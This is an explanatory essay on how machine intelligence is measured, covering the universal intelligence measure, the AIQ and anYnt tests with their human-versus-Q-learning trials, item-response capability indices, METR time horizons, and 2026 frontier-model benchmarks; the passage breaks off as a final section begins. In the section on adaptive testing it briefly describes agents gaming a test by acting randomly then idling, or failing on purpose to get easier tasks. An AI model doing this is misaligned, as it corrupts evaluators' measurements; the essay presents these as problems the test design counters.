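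Sometimes it is best to leave two agents unranked. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the assumption that all intelligent beings fit on a single line, and argues that even a highly capable AI system may fail at seemingly obvious tasks. When abilities are this uneven, an evaluator can report whether one agent dominates the other on the chosen tests and, if neither does, list what each is better at.

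## Building a test that can be run, and giving it to machines and people

Universal intelligence is a sum over infinitely many environments, but a tester can estimate it from a sample. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives a procedure for doing this. The tester draws environment programs at random, lets the agent play each one for a fixed number of rounds, and averages the rewards.

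Random drawing takes care of the weights. If the tester picks each bit of a program by tossing a coin, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, and a particular 21-bit program half as often. The estimated score of agent π is therefore a plain average over the N programs in the sample:

Υ̂(π) = (V̂₁ + V̂₂ + … + V̂ₙ) / N

where each V̂ is the reward that π collects in a single trial of one program.

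The tester never has to find K, which no program can compute. But the tester learns only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment is. The weights also shift a little, because an environment comes up more often if many different programs produce it.

### What can go wrong with random programs

Some random programs never answer, and no general method can pick them all out beforehand. Legg and Veness discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. Some of the others would have answered eventually, but raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores.

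The definition requires a program's total reward to stay below 1, but no one can check this for an arbitrary program either. The test therefore allows any reward between −100 and +100 in each round and stops after a fixed number of rounds. It doesn't discount later rewards, because discounting would give the most weight to the early rounds, when the agent has learned least.

Many short programs make useless environments because they ignore the agent's actions or write nothing. Legg and Veness throw out every program that lacks an instruction to read input or one to write output, and they delete pointless code such as a plus followed by a minus. They found the remaining programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many of those with thirty symbols looked incomprehensible to them.

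A small sample of programs can put agents in the wrong order. Suppose an agent's results on single programs have a standard deviation of 60 points. A sample of 100 programs then gives its average to within about 12 points, and a sample of 10,000 to within about 1.2. Agents may differ by only a few points, so 100 programs would not be enough to order them reliably.

An agent may also learn the patterns common to the generator's programs instead of learning each environment. Short random programs resemble one another, so an agent that remembers earlier ones can start each new one with a good guess. The tester can reset the agent between programs, but the engineer's tuning can still fit it to the generator. Researchers routinely try many settings and report the best, which score well partly because they happen to suit the generator.

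### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness called their test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Its reference machine runs BF, a language by Urban Müller with eight symbols, which move a pointer left or right along a tape, add or subtract 1, read, write, and start or end a loop. BF is easy to sample because every sequence of symbols that the sampler produces is a valid program. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can include chance.

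A program of just three symbols can define an environment. If the input begins with the agent's latest action, a number from 0 to 4, the program `,..` reads that action and writes it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. After scaling, action 4 earns +100 and action 0 earns −100, so a good agent soon learns to keep choosing 4.

An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the rewards change sign. Agents that ignore their rewards, including the random agent, therefore average 0. Alexander and Hutter later used the same arrangement in their symmetric machines.

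With 10,000 programs and 100,000 rounds in each, a single score takes a billion rounds of play, so Legg and Veness looked for ways to get a more precise estimate from the same number of samples. They ran every program in both versions. When comparing agents, they could use the same programs for each, so that no agent got an easier set by chance. They also grouped programs by length and by patterns of symbols, sampled more from the groups where results varied most, and corrected the average for the uneven sampling. In one agent's test, sampling this way cut the share of programs with 10 symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%.

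They tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest in the longest trials.

| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability |
| Freq | Takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations, and sometimes tries another |
| Q(0) | Learns a value for each action after each observation, counting later rewards as well as the next one |
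| Q(λ) | Works like Q(0), but passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns to predict from recent history and simulates possible futures before acting |

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored zero. In shorter trials the learning agents scored lower but kept their order, except for MC-AIXI, which seems to need longer to learn its more complex model of the environment. More simulations per move consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond eight steps of context, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

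Ranking six simple agents in the expected order is modest evidence that the test works, since it could still misrank others. Legg and Veness grant that no experiment can show that a test of intelligence is correct. They were more interested in whether the reference machine would cause problems. The results stayed much the same when they used 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, gave the agents more observations, and swapped the order of observation and reward. BF was also the first and only reference machine they tried, which gave them some hope that it was not a special case.

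### What happened when someone repeated the experiments

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague reports running the test again with new samples of programs. In the default settings, Freq and the three Q-learning agents came within 1.4 points of their original scores at every trial length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in the shortest trials and 4.3 points lower in the longest, possibly because its original settings are unknown. The order of the agents' best scores did not change.

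Results varied more between different settings of a single agent than between the agents overall, so a careless choice of settings could easily reverse a ranking. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI, which averaged 47.5 points in the longest trials. One group of 192 combinations averaged 51.9, while a group of 16 in which the agent planned only one round ahead averaged 26.8.

The number of symbols mattered too, contrary to the original finding. As it rose from 2 to 20, scores fell for every agent except Freq, MC-AIXI's score fell most, and the ranking changed. The number of symbols is a setting of the reference machine, so the choice of machine affected the order here, even though no one had chosen it to favor a particular agent. Vadinský suspects that the agents' settings had been tuned too closely to the five-symbol machine.

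Adding observation symbols, by contrast, made no significant difference to the average scores. Going from one symbol to three gives a simple Q-learning agent 625 table entries to fill instead of 25, which should slow it down if the extra symbols varied much, so perhaps they rarely do. Vadinský lists the role of observations as an open question and identifies several kinds of poor environment that pass the filters. In one kind, the reward depends only on chance, so no agent can expect more than 0. The highest achievable AIQ is therefore below 100, and a score of 50 can't be read as half of what is possible.

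Vadinský judges the AIQ test reliable overall, but adds that the small differences between agents may mean it is not yet complex enough (*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, 2018). In a review from the same year, Vadinský still found AIQ the most suitable practical test available (*An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, 2018).

### Levin complexity as a replacement for K

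José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a different test a year before AIQ. It starts with easy environments and moves to harder ones if the agent does well, so the tester has to know how complex each environment is. Random sampling doesn't provide that information. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore replace K with a measure from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which counts a program's running time as well as its length:

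Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)] among programs p that print x

Kt adds one bit for every doubling of the running time. Suppose a 20-bit program prints a string in about a million steps (2²⁰), and a 30-bit program prints the same string in 16 steps. Length plus the time term is 20 + 20 = 40 for the short program and 30 + 4 = 34 for the long one. For this string, K is therefore at most 20 and Kt is at most 34.

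K is incomputable because a shorter program may still be running, and nobody can tell in general whether it will ever stop and print the string. Kt avoids this problem by counting running time as well as program length. Once the tester has found a program with a score of 34, a 20-bit program can score lower only if it finishes in fewer than 2¹⁴ steps, so the tester can abandon it after that. Programs of 34 bits or more can't score lower, however fast they run. The search is therefore finite, although in this example it could take nearly 600 billion steps.

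Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the C-test of the late 1990s, and a new version of the test appeared in 2026. In the C-test, people continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every second letter, so the next letter is g. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But calculating complexities took a lot of computation. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion others.

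An environment has no final output, so its total running time may be infinite. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead count the longest time the environment takes to respond in any of the first *n* rounds. They need the limit because some environments keep getting slower. In one of their examples, the output in each round depends on whether the round number is prime, which takes longer to check as the numbers grow. Without a limit, that environment would have infinite complexity.

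Including running time in the measure also has a practical benefit. A very short program can take hours to respond, and it would have a large weight under K even though nobody could use it in a test. Under Kt, its weight halves each time its response time doubles.

### Environments in which actions matter

A test wastes time if the agent can't affect its reward, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only reward-sensitive environments. In these environments, after any sequence of actions, the agent must still have at least two ways to continue that lead to different total rewards within a set number of rounds. Mistakes may be permanent as long as this condition holds.

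Many ordinary games fail this condition. In draughts, a player can reach a position in which every move loses against a good opponent. The tester could fix this by giving points for lasting longer, so that losing in 45 moves scores higher than losing in 25.

The condition also rules out the hell that Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI follow a fixed policy, since no action there changes the reward. But a hell with very small differences in reward would still be allowed. The tester could exclude it by requiring a minimum difference, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention.

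Rewards run from −1 to 1, and every environment must be balanced, which means that a random agent earns 0 on average. In one example, a robot has three buttons, each below a cup. A white ball lies in one cup and a black ball in another. Pressing the button below the white ball earns 1, the black ball costs 1, and the empty cup is worth 0. In each round, one of four arrangements comes up with equal probability:

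| Arrangement | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| White, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **−0.25** | **−0.25** |

A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, one that always presses the first button averages 0.5, and one that looks for the white ball gets 1 every time. Because acting at random always averages 0, the tester can average results from different environments and run more rounds without inflating anyone's score.

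When a test is timed and scored by average reward, an agent can cheat by acting at random until its average is positive and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe respond by counting fewer rewards the longer the agent has been idle. If it makes ten moves in the first 6 seconds of a minute and then stops, only its first reward counts, and if it stops after a single lucky move, no reward counts.

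### Matching the difficulty to the agent

The full version is an anytime test, which means that the tester can stop it at any moment and read off a score that becomes more accurate with more time. It begins with an environment of the lowest complexity, which the agent may play for one microsecond. The test then repeats three steps:

- It multiplies the complexity level by 1 + R/2, where R is the agent's average reward in the environment just played.
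- It makes the next time limit half as long again.
- It chooses an unused environment close to the new complexity level.

The final score is the average reward over all the environments. No environment appears twice, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one.

The link between reward and difficulty discourages agents from failing on purpose to get back to easier tasks. If an agent earns a reward of 1, its difficulty level rises by half. To return to its earlier level, it must then earn about −0.67, so its average reward over the two environments is only 0.17.

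The time limit puts people at a much greater disadvantage than programs. Someone who needs four seconds per move can't act at all in the first 38 environments, which take about ten seconds in total. A 20-minute test has room for about 50 environments, so even someone who played perfectly in the rest would average no more than about 0.25. A fast program with the same ability could score close to 1. A longer test reduces the effect, and a tester who knows something about the agent can start with a longer time limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts rounds instead of seconds. They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions, since a low score on the timed version and a high score on the other would indicate that the agent is intelligent but slow.

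### The anYnt project's simplified test

The anYnt project, based at the Technical University of Valencia, turned the proposal into software. Each environment consists of a few connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move between them. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Both follow the same kind of pattern, so the environments are balanced. The agent being tested also moves, and does well if it stays close to Good and away from Evil.

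The first versions of the test left out much of the theory. Good and Evil repeated a fixed series of moves and did not react to anything. The test did not adapt to the agent or take speed into account. The researchers estimated the complexity of an environment by compressing a description of it with ordinary software, instead of using Kt.

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared four programs in a machine-only trial. One moved at random. Another, the follower, moved to Good's cell whenever Good was next to it and otherwise moved at random. A third, the oracle, knew in advance where Good would go next. The fourth was Q-learning, a standard program for learning from rewards. In one environment with eight cells, after 10,000 rounds, the random program averaged 0, the follower just under 0.5, Q-learning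 about 0.63 and the oracle about 0.83. Q-learning started slowly but overtook the follower by learning the pattern. Over hundreds of environments, only Q-learning's results fell clearly as complexity rose.

Q-learning keeps a table with a value Q for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every move it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · (best value in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

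Here *r* is the reward, α controls how far each result moves the entry, and γ controls how much later rewards count. The researchers set α to 0.05 and γ to 0.35, rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 2, and started every entry at 2. The best possible reward then raises an entry from 2 to 2.035, and a neutral one lowers it to 1.985. Although these changes are small, a program that picks the highest entry will repeat a move that earned a high reward and try another after a low one.

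### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, then gave the test to 20 people and to a Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person took a different test of seven exercises, and the program took all 20 tests. The exercises had three to nine cells and lasted 20 to 80 rounds each, for a total of 350 rounds per test. At an estimated four seconds per move, a person needed a little over 20 minutes.

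People used a mouse to play. They saw cells as coloured squares, with thicker borders around those they could reach, and themselves as a circle. Good and Evil appeared as neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have given Evil away. A green circle with an upward arrow meant a positive reward, a red circle with a downward arrow a negative one, and a grey circle a neutral one. The program received the same information as data. Neither the people nor the program was told in advance which symbol was Good.

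The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, with standard deviations of 0.150 and 0.122. The researchers used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which checks whether differences between conditions are larger than chance would explain. They found no significant difference between people and program (F = 0.461, p = 0.506), no significant effect of the number of cells (p = 0.877), and no sign that either did relatively better in larger spaces (p = 0.656).

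A non-significant result does not prove a tie, especially with only 20 people. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the people's average that runs from about 0.09 below the program's to about 0.05 above it, so the trial is consistent with a small human advantage but not a large one.

People and Q-learning both tended to earn less reward when the pattern was more complex. Across all exercises, the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning, both clearly significant. The table gives the correlations for each size of space.

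| Cells | Rounds | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −0.47 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 30 | −0.13 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| 6 | 50 | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| 7 | 60 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 70 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| 9 | 80 | −0.15 | −0.47 |

All seven correlations are significant for Q-learning, but only those for three and six cells are significant for people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people carried what they had learned from one exercise to the next, whereas Q-learning started each one from scratch, but they did not have enough data to confirm this.

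### Why the people did no better

In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Javier Insa Cabrera (2011) required the measured difference between people and programs to match the real difference one would expect before the comparison could count as a success. By that standard, a near-tie counts against the test. The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. But this reasoning assumes that people are far ahead on a universal scale, and Legg said in 2008 that nobody knew whether they were.

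There are good reasons to distrust this comparison. The researchers chose Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 rounds. That is four billion rounds of practice with the same kind of environment, while each person had 350. The program kept only its settings between exercises, but those were what the practice had improved.

The exercises were also short and simple, but that alone is a poor explanation of the result, because longer and harder exercises would not necessarily have helped people. Participants found some of the more complex patterns very difficult, and Q-learning might have been further ahead in longer exercises because it needs many rounds to reach its best performance.

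A better explanation is that the exercises gave people little chance to use what they know. Knowing about roads, tools or other people doesn't help anyone guess where a symbol will move next in a random space. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the way the test chooses environments. It favours short descriptions, which makes very simple patterns common and, in their view, leaves no room for rich interaction even when an environment's complexity is high. They wanted environments that react more, call for social skills and let an agent build on earlier knowledge. But they also recognised that a test that relies on knowledge can end up measuring what an agent has already learned, as a quiz show does, instead of how well it learns.

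The lack of other minds may matter as much, since Good and Evil moved in a fixed pattern. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had argued the year before that animals evolved among competitors and partners, so a realistic test should contain other agents. They cited a study in which children and chimpanzees dealt with the physical world about equally well, but the children were better at dealing with others. A random program has almost no chance of producing a society by itself, so they proposed testing agents alone first and then placing agents of similar ability in the same environment, where they would have to compete or cooperate.

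Legg and Veness suspected another cause, that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also objected that the anYnt environments did not come from a universal reference machine. That objection is fair, because the trial gave equal weight to seven sizes of space, so its averages are not estimates of universal intelligence. But their suspicion about random patterns may also apply to their own test, AIQ. Its environments are random programs, and many of the longer ones made no sense even to them. They reported no human scores, but there is little reason to expect that people would have done much better on it.

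So the measure may rank people modestly, at least against programs that learn simple patterns quickly. The trial is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it. It does show that university staff had no large advantage over a well-tuned 1980s algorithm at following a repeating pattern, where their knowledge of the world didn't help. That result deserves serious attention if intelligence is the ability to learn from nothing, but anyone who thinks intelligence includes building on a lifetime of learning will say that the test left out most of it.

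Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also concluded that a test can work among people, or among machines, and still fail to place both on one scale. Simple programs had already done well on IQ tests, and now one had done well on a test derived from mathematics. The researchers continued the project and made new ways of choosing environments their priority. For further work, the thesis lists social behaviour, better adaptation of complexity and more reliable results. The researchers proposed to call the field universal psychometrics. By 2012 the project had a test named Lambda One, and *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa Cabrera, Hernandez Orallo and colleagues, 2012) again presented Levin's measure as a way around the incomputability of K.

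### Later runs and language models

The AIQ test has stayed in use longer. Vadinský and Zeman's *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2024) uses it to compare Q-learning with two programs that learn with neural networks, VPG and PPO. With enough training time, all three reached similar maximum scores. In short trials they differed widely. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. Q-learning is a much older method than the other two, so the similar maximum scores support Vadinský's earlier doubt about whether the test's environments are complex enough.

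None of these runs included a language model, and neither test seems to be commonly used to evaluate them. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since with 10,000 programs, even trials of 1,000 rounds would require ten million replies from the model, and trials of 100,000 rounds would require a billion. A tester could use fewer programs, but then the margin of error might be larger than the differences between models.

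A language model that is allowed to write code could write a Q-learning program in its first few rounds and let that program play the rest. The tester would need a rule for whether to score the model or the program. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by behaviour alone, so by their standard the model should get the credit.

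## Placing present AI on the scale

Legg ranked the AI of 2008 low because each system was strong in one domain and could not adapt to others. That no longer describes the leading models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports that this single system leads in software engineering, science, cybersecurity and professional work, and has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems.

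A model may do many jobs only because its training covered them, whereas an agent scores high on universal intelligence mostly by working out new environments as it goes. Before ranking a model, we have to decide what counts as the agent.

### The trained model and the algorithm that trained it

A language model is the result of a training run. A learning algorithm starts with a network of random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them until the network predicts text well and earns reward on practice tasks. The developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model.

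AIXI has had no training and begins every environment with only its prior. *From AGI to ASI* therefore compares AIXI with a training algorithm, and holds that anyone who compares it with a trained model should first give it the same training data. Without that data, AIXI would do badly on a question about contract law that a language model answers at once, because it would never have seen any English. AIXI still has the higher universal intelligence, because an environment that asks about contract law in English takes a very long program to specify and so has almost no weight in the measure.

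A tester can get three different agents from one training run. If the tester clears the conversation after every round, the model sees only the latest observation and can't learn during play. If the tester keeps the conversation, the weights are still frozen, but the model can read what happened earlier and adjust to it, which researchers call in-context learning. The third agent is the learning algorithm itself, which starts from random weights and changes them after each reward.

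Suppose a game has two buttons, and the pattern of earlier rounds determines which one pays. Without the conversation, the model is right half the time. With it, the model guesses for 10 rounds, then finds most of the pattern and is right 90% of the time. The learning algorithm guesses for 10,000 rounds and is right every time after that. With these invented figures, the shares of correct presses are:

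| Agent | After 1,000 rounds | After 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, conversation cleared | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frozen model, conversation kept | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Learning algorithm from scratch | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The learning algorithm overtakes the in-context learner after about 50,000 rounds. Universal intelligence would probably rank the in-context learner higher, because the measure's weights favour agents that earn their reward early. The measure also gives the trained model full credit for what its developers put into it, just as it would for a stored table of AIXI's moves.

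There is no natural boundary between an agent and the people and software around it. Deep Blue could not adapt, but IBM's engineers could have reprogrammed it, and a company that retrains its model every few months is itself an agent that learns slowly. In practice, published scores apply to a combination of frozen weights, a conversation, tools and a limit on computing. The same weights in different software are a different agent and may rank differently.

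### From test results to a capability index

Nobody has calculated a language model's universal intelligence, so evaluators rank models by their benchmark results. A plain average of these results uses arbitrary weights, and it is also hard to apply because evaluators have not given every model the same tests. They retire a test once new models get nearly everything right, and an old model would have failed the replacement outright.

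Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can handle this. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, applies a common version to language models:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

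The slope a determines how sharply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. When ability θ equals difficulty b, P is one half. Rearranging the formula gives a(θ − b) = ln(P / (1 − P)), so we can use a model's test result and the slope to calculate how far its ability is above or below the test's difficulty.

Here is an example with three models and two tests, in which every slope is 1 and all the questions in a test are equally difficult.

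| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 50% | 4 |

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set A's ability to 0. A gets half the easy test right, so that test's difficulty is also 0. B's 88% on the easy test corresponds to a gap of 2, so B's ability is 2. B's 12% on the hard test corresponds to a gap of −2, so that test's difficulty is 4. C gets half the hard test right, so C's ability is also 4. A and C have no test in common, but we can compare them because B took both tests. The formula also predicts that C would get 98% on the easy test and A would get 2% on the hard one. With many models and tests, a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results.

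The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, doesn't change the predictions. Whether equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in ability depends on the shape of the curve, because a different curve could fit the same results and keep the models in the same order but space them differently.

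The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a scale of this kind. It combines many benchmarks to compare models over time. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 with 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Newer versions of Fable and Astra took the top two places in November.

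These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In Epoch AI's list of earlier models, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and o1-mini's is five points wide. Changes over time are much clearer. Since the first models trained to reason step by step appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a three-point lead is about eleven weeks of progress.

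Scores also change after a model's release. An earlier breakdown in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. In October they had 169 and 166, presumably because Epoch had added results. Legg and Hutter warned that an unchanged machine's score could drift if the scale depended on other machines. The drift here is small, but as large as the gaps between the leading models.

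The method also weights tests implicitly. A test with a steep slope has more influence on a model's estimated ability, and a test gets a steep slope when its results agree with those of the other tests. If a benchmark measures an unusual skill on which the models rank quite differently, the method treats much of that difference as noise. A capability index's weights therefore depend on which tests people happened to write, whereas those in universal intelligence depend on program length.

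### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand, human working time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures, using the human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its chance of success is 50%.

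Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, and a(θ − b) falls by 0.7 each time the task length doubles. It completes about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can replace a person for four hours.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) expected horizons of about a day by the end of the year, and the leading models now often finish software tasks of that length. It estimated that horizons double roughly twice a year. In May, according to the newsletter heeki, Anthropic said the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete was doubling every four months. Horizons would grow fourfold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

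Hours are a more natural unit than points, but they measure how difficult a task is for people. A computer can calculate a hundred digits of pi almost instantly, though doing it by hand takes a person a long time. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of task. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for writing software. A model with a five-hour horizon on software would then have a horizon of three to eight minutes on screen tasks. At two doublings a year, that gap is about three years of progress.

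That gap may have changed since February. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into small, unfamiliar games. Most benchmarks include instructions, but these games have no stated rules or goal, so the agent has to act to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The designers chose games that people can solve without any training. Of the widely reported tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Legg and Hutter's loop of action, observation and reward.

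GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the test. The newsletter Latent Space calls it completely saturated, meaning that a better model could not score noticeably higher. A system that could only repeat what it had learned in training would be unlikely to score this high, so the result is strong evidence against putting current models in the same class as Deep Blue.

The comparison with older models is less clear. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. Memory matters here as it did for Legg's table learners, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning after every move may have to work out the rules again each time. The 99.9% is therefore a score for Astra with the adapter, which may account for some of its lead over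 older models.

MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. That seems right. People designed the games to be interesting and solvable, so the games probably share features, such as objects and goals, that a random program would lack.

Longer games leave more room for improvement. In Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark, models play the deck-building strategy game *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. They still do worse than top players at the hardest setting.

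| Hardest difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire* | 17% | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | 35% | 95% |

The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models know a lot about it. The sequel came out this year, which makes it a better test of adaptation, although its hardest setting is easier than the original's. Whether Astra does better in the sequel, relative to top players, depends on the measure. It wins a fifth as often as they do in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. But a capability index compares the odds of winning, and the top players' odds are about 28 times Astra's in the original and about 35 times in the sequel. The results show that Astra can play a fairly new game well, but they don't show whether novelty hurts it more than it hurts people.

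### Whether one number is enough

A single score makes sense if models that do better on one test also tend to do better on others. This holds between generations of models. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, on OSWorld and on Terminal Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks. Newer models also do better at paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often a client would accept an AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

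Among models of the same generation, the pattern is much weaker. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable's 167. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's index, but Opus passed 9.2% of attempts and Astra 4.8% on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments in which an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found no universal winner in independent tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields, from chip design to law, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but call it bad at software engineering.

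One simple statistical model can produce both patterns. Suppose an AI model's score in each field is its general level plus a deviation for that field, typically about three points up or down, roughly in line with Lee's figures. A model with a one-point lead in general level would then be ahead in any given field only about 59% of the time. A 14-point lead, equal to a year's progress, raises that to more than 99.9%. A strong common factor will therefore appear in a study covering several years of models, but may barely appear in one limited to this month's leaders.

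A common factor in test scores doesn't have to reflect a common ability. Newer models have usually had more computing power and better training data, which would raise all their scores together even if the underlying skills were largely unrelated. Reddy argues that any general factor in language models reflects their training data, architecture and sensitivity to prompts, and shares nothing with the general factor in people. This is plausible but has not been demonstrated. Even if an index doesn't measure a real trait, it can predict results on new tasks well, as long as they resemble the tasks used to build it.

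Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They show that a model's rank on the ARC puzzles, which many people treat as a test of intelligence, poorly predicts its rank on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Generality starts from expected performance over a broad range of tasks. This average has the same form as universal intelligence and also needs weights for the tasks.

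They also point out that an average can hide how an agent fails. Suppose a fourth model, D, gets 50% on both the easy and the hard test. Its score on the hard test alone would imply an ability of 4, and its score on the easy test alone would imply 0. If the tests have the same number of questions, the best single estimate is 2, so D ties with B. But B gets 88% on easy questions and 12% on hard ones, so difficulty helps predict whether B will succeed, which it doesn't for D. Dhar and colleagues would plot success against difficulty and count a model as more general if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks. This separates B from D, but a model that can do only the simplest tasks would also count as very general, so testers have to report capability too.

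D is a small example of what the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue that AI will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. An obvious blunder therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and a brilliant result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee broad ability. They accept a definition of general intelligence very close to Legg and Hutter's but argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices. If one scheme gives a system a score of 3.56, another scheme that is about equally plausible will give a very different score.

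Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that these scales depend on arbitrary choices. Epoch's index depends on which benchmarks exist, and universal intelligence depends on a reference machine. But arbitrary weights matter only when they could change the answer. GPT-6 Astra would rank above o1-mini under almost any reasonable weighting of intellectual tasks, even if nobody can say by how much. The order of Astra and Fable does depend on the weights, so the objection fully applies to that comparison. The objection is also stronger for tasks that few of these benchmarks include, such as grasping objects with five fingers or responding to emotional cues.

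### Two models level on the index and 17 points apart at work

Epoch tested its own index against real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task with no human help, and the researchers graded the result by the criteria they would use for a colleague's work.

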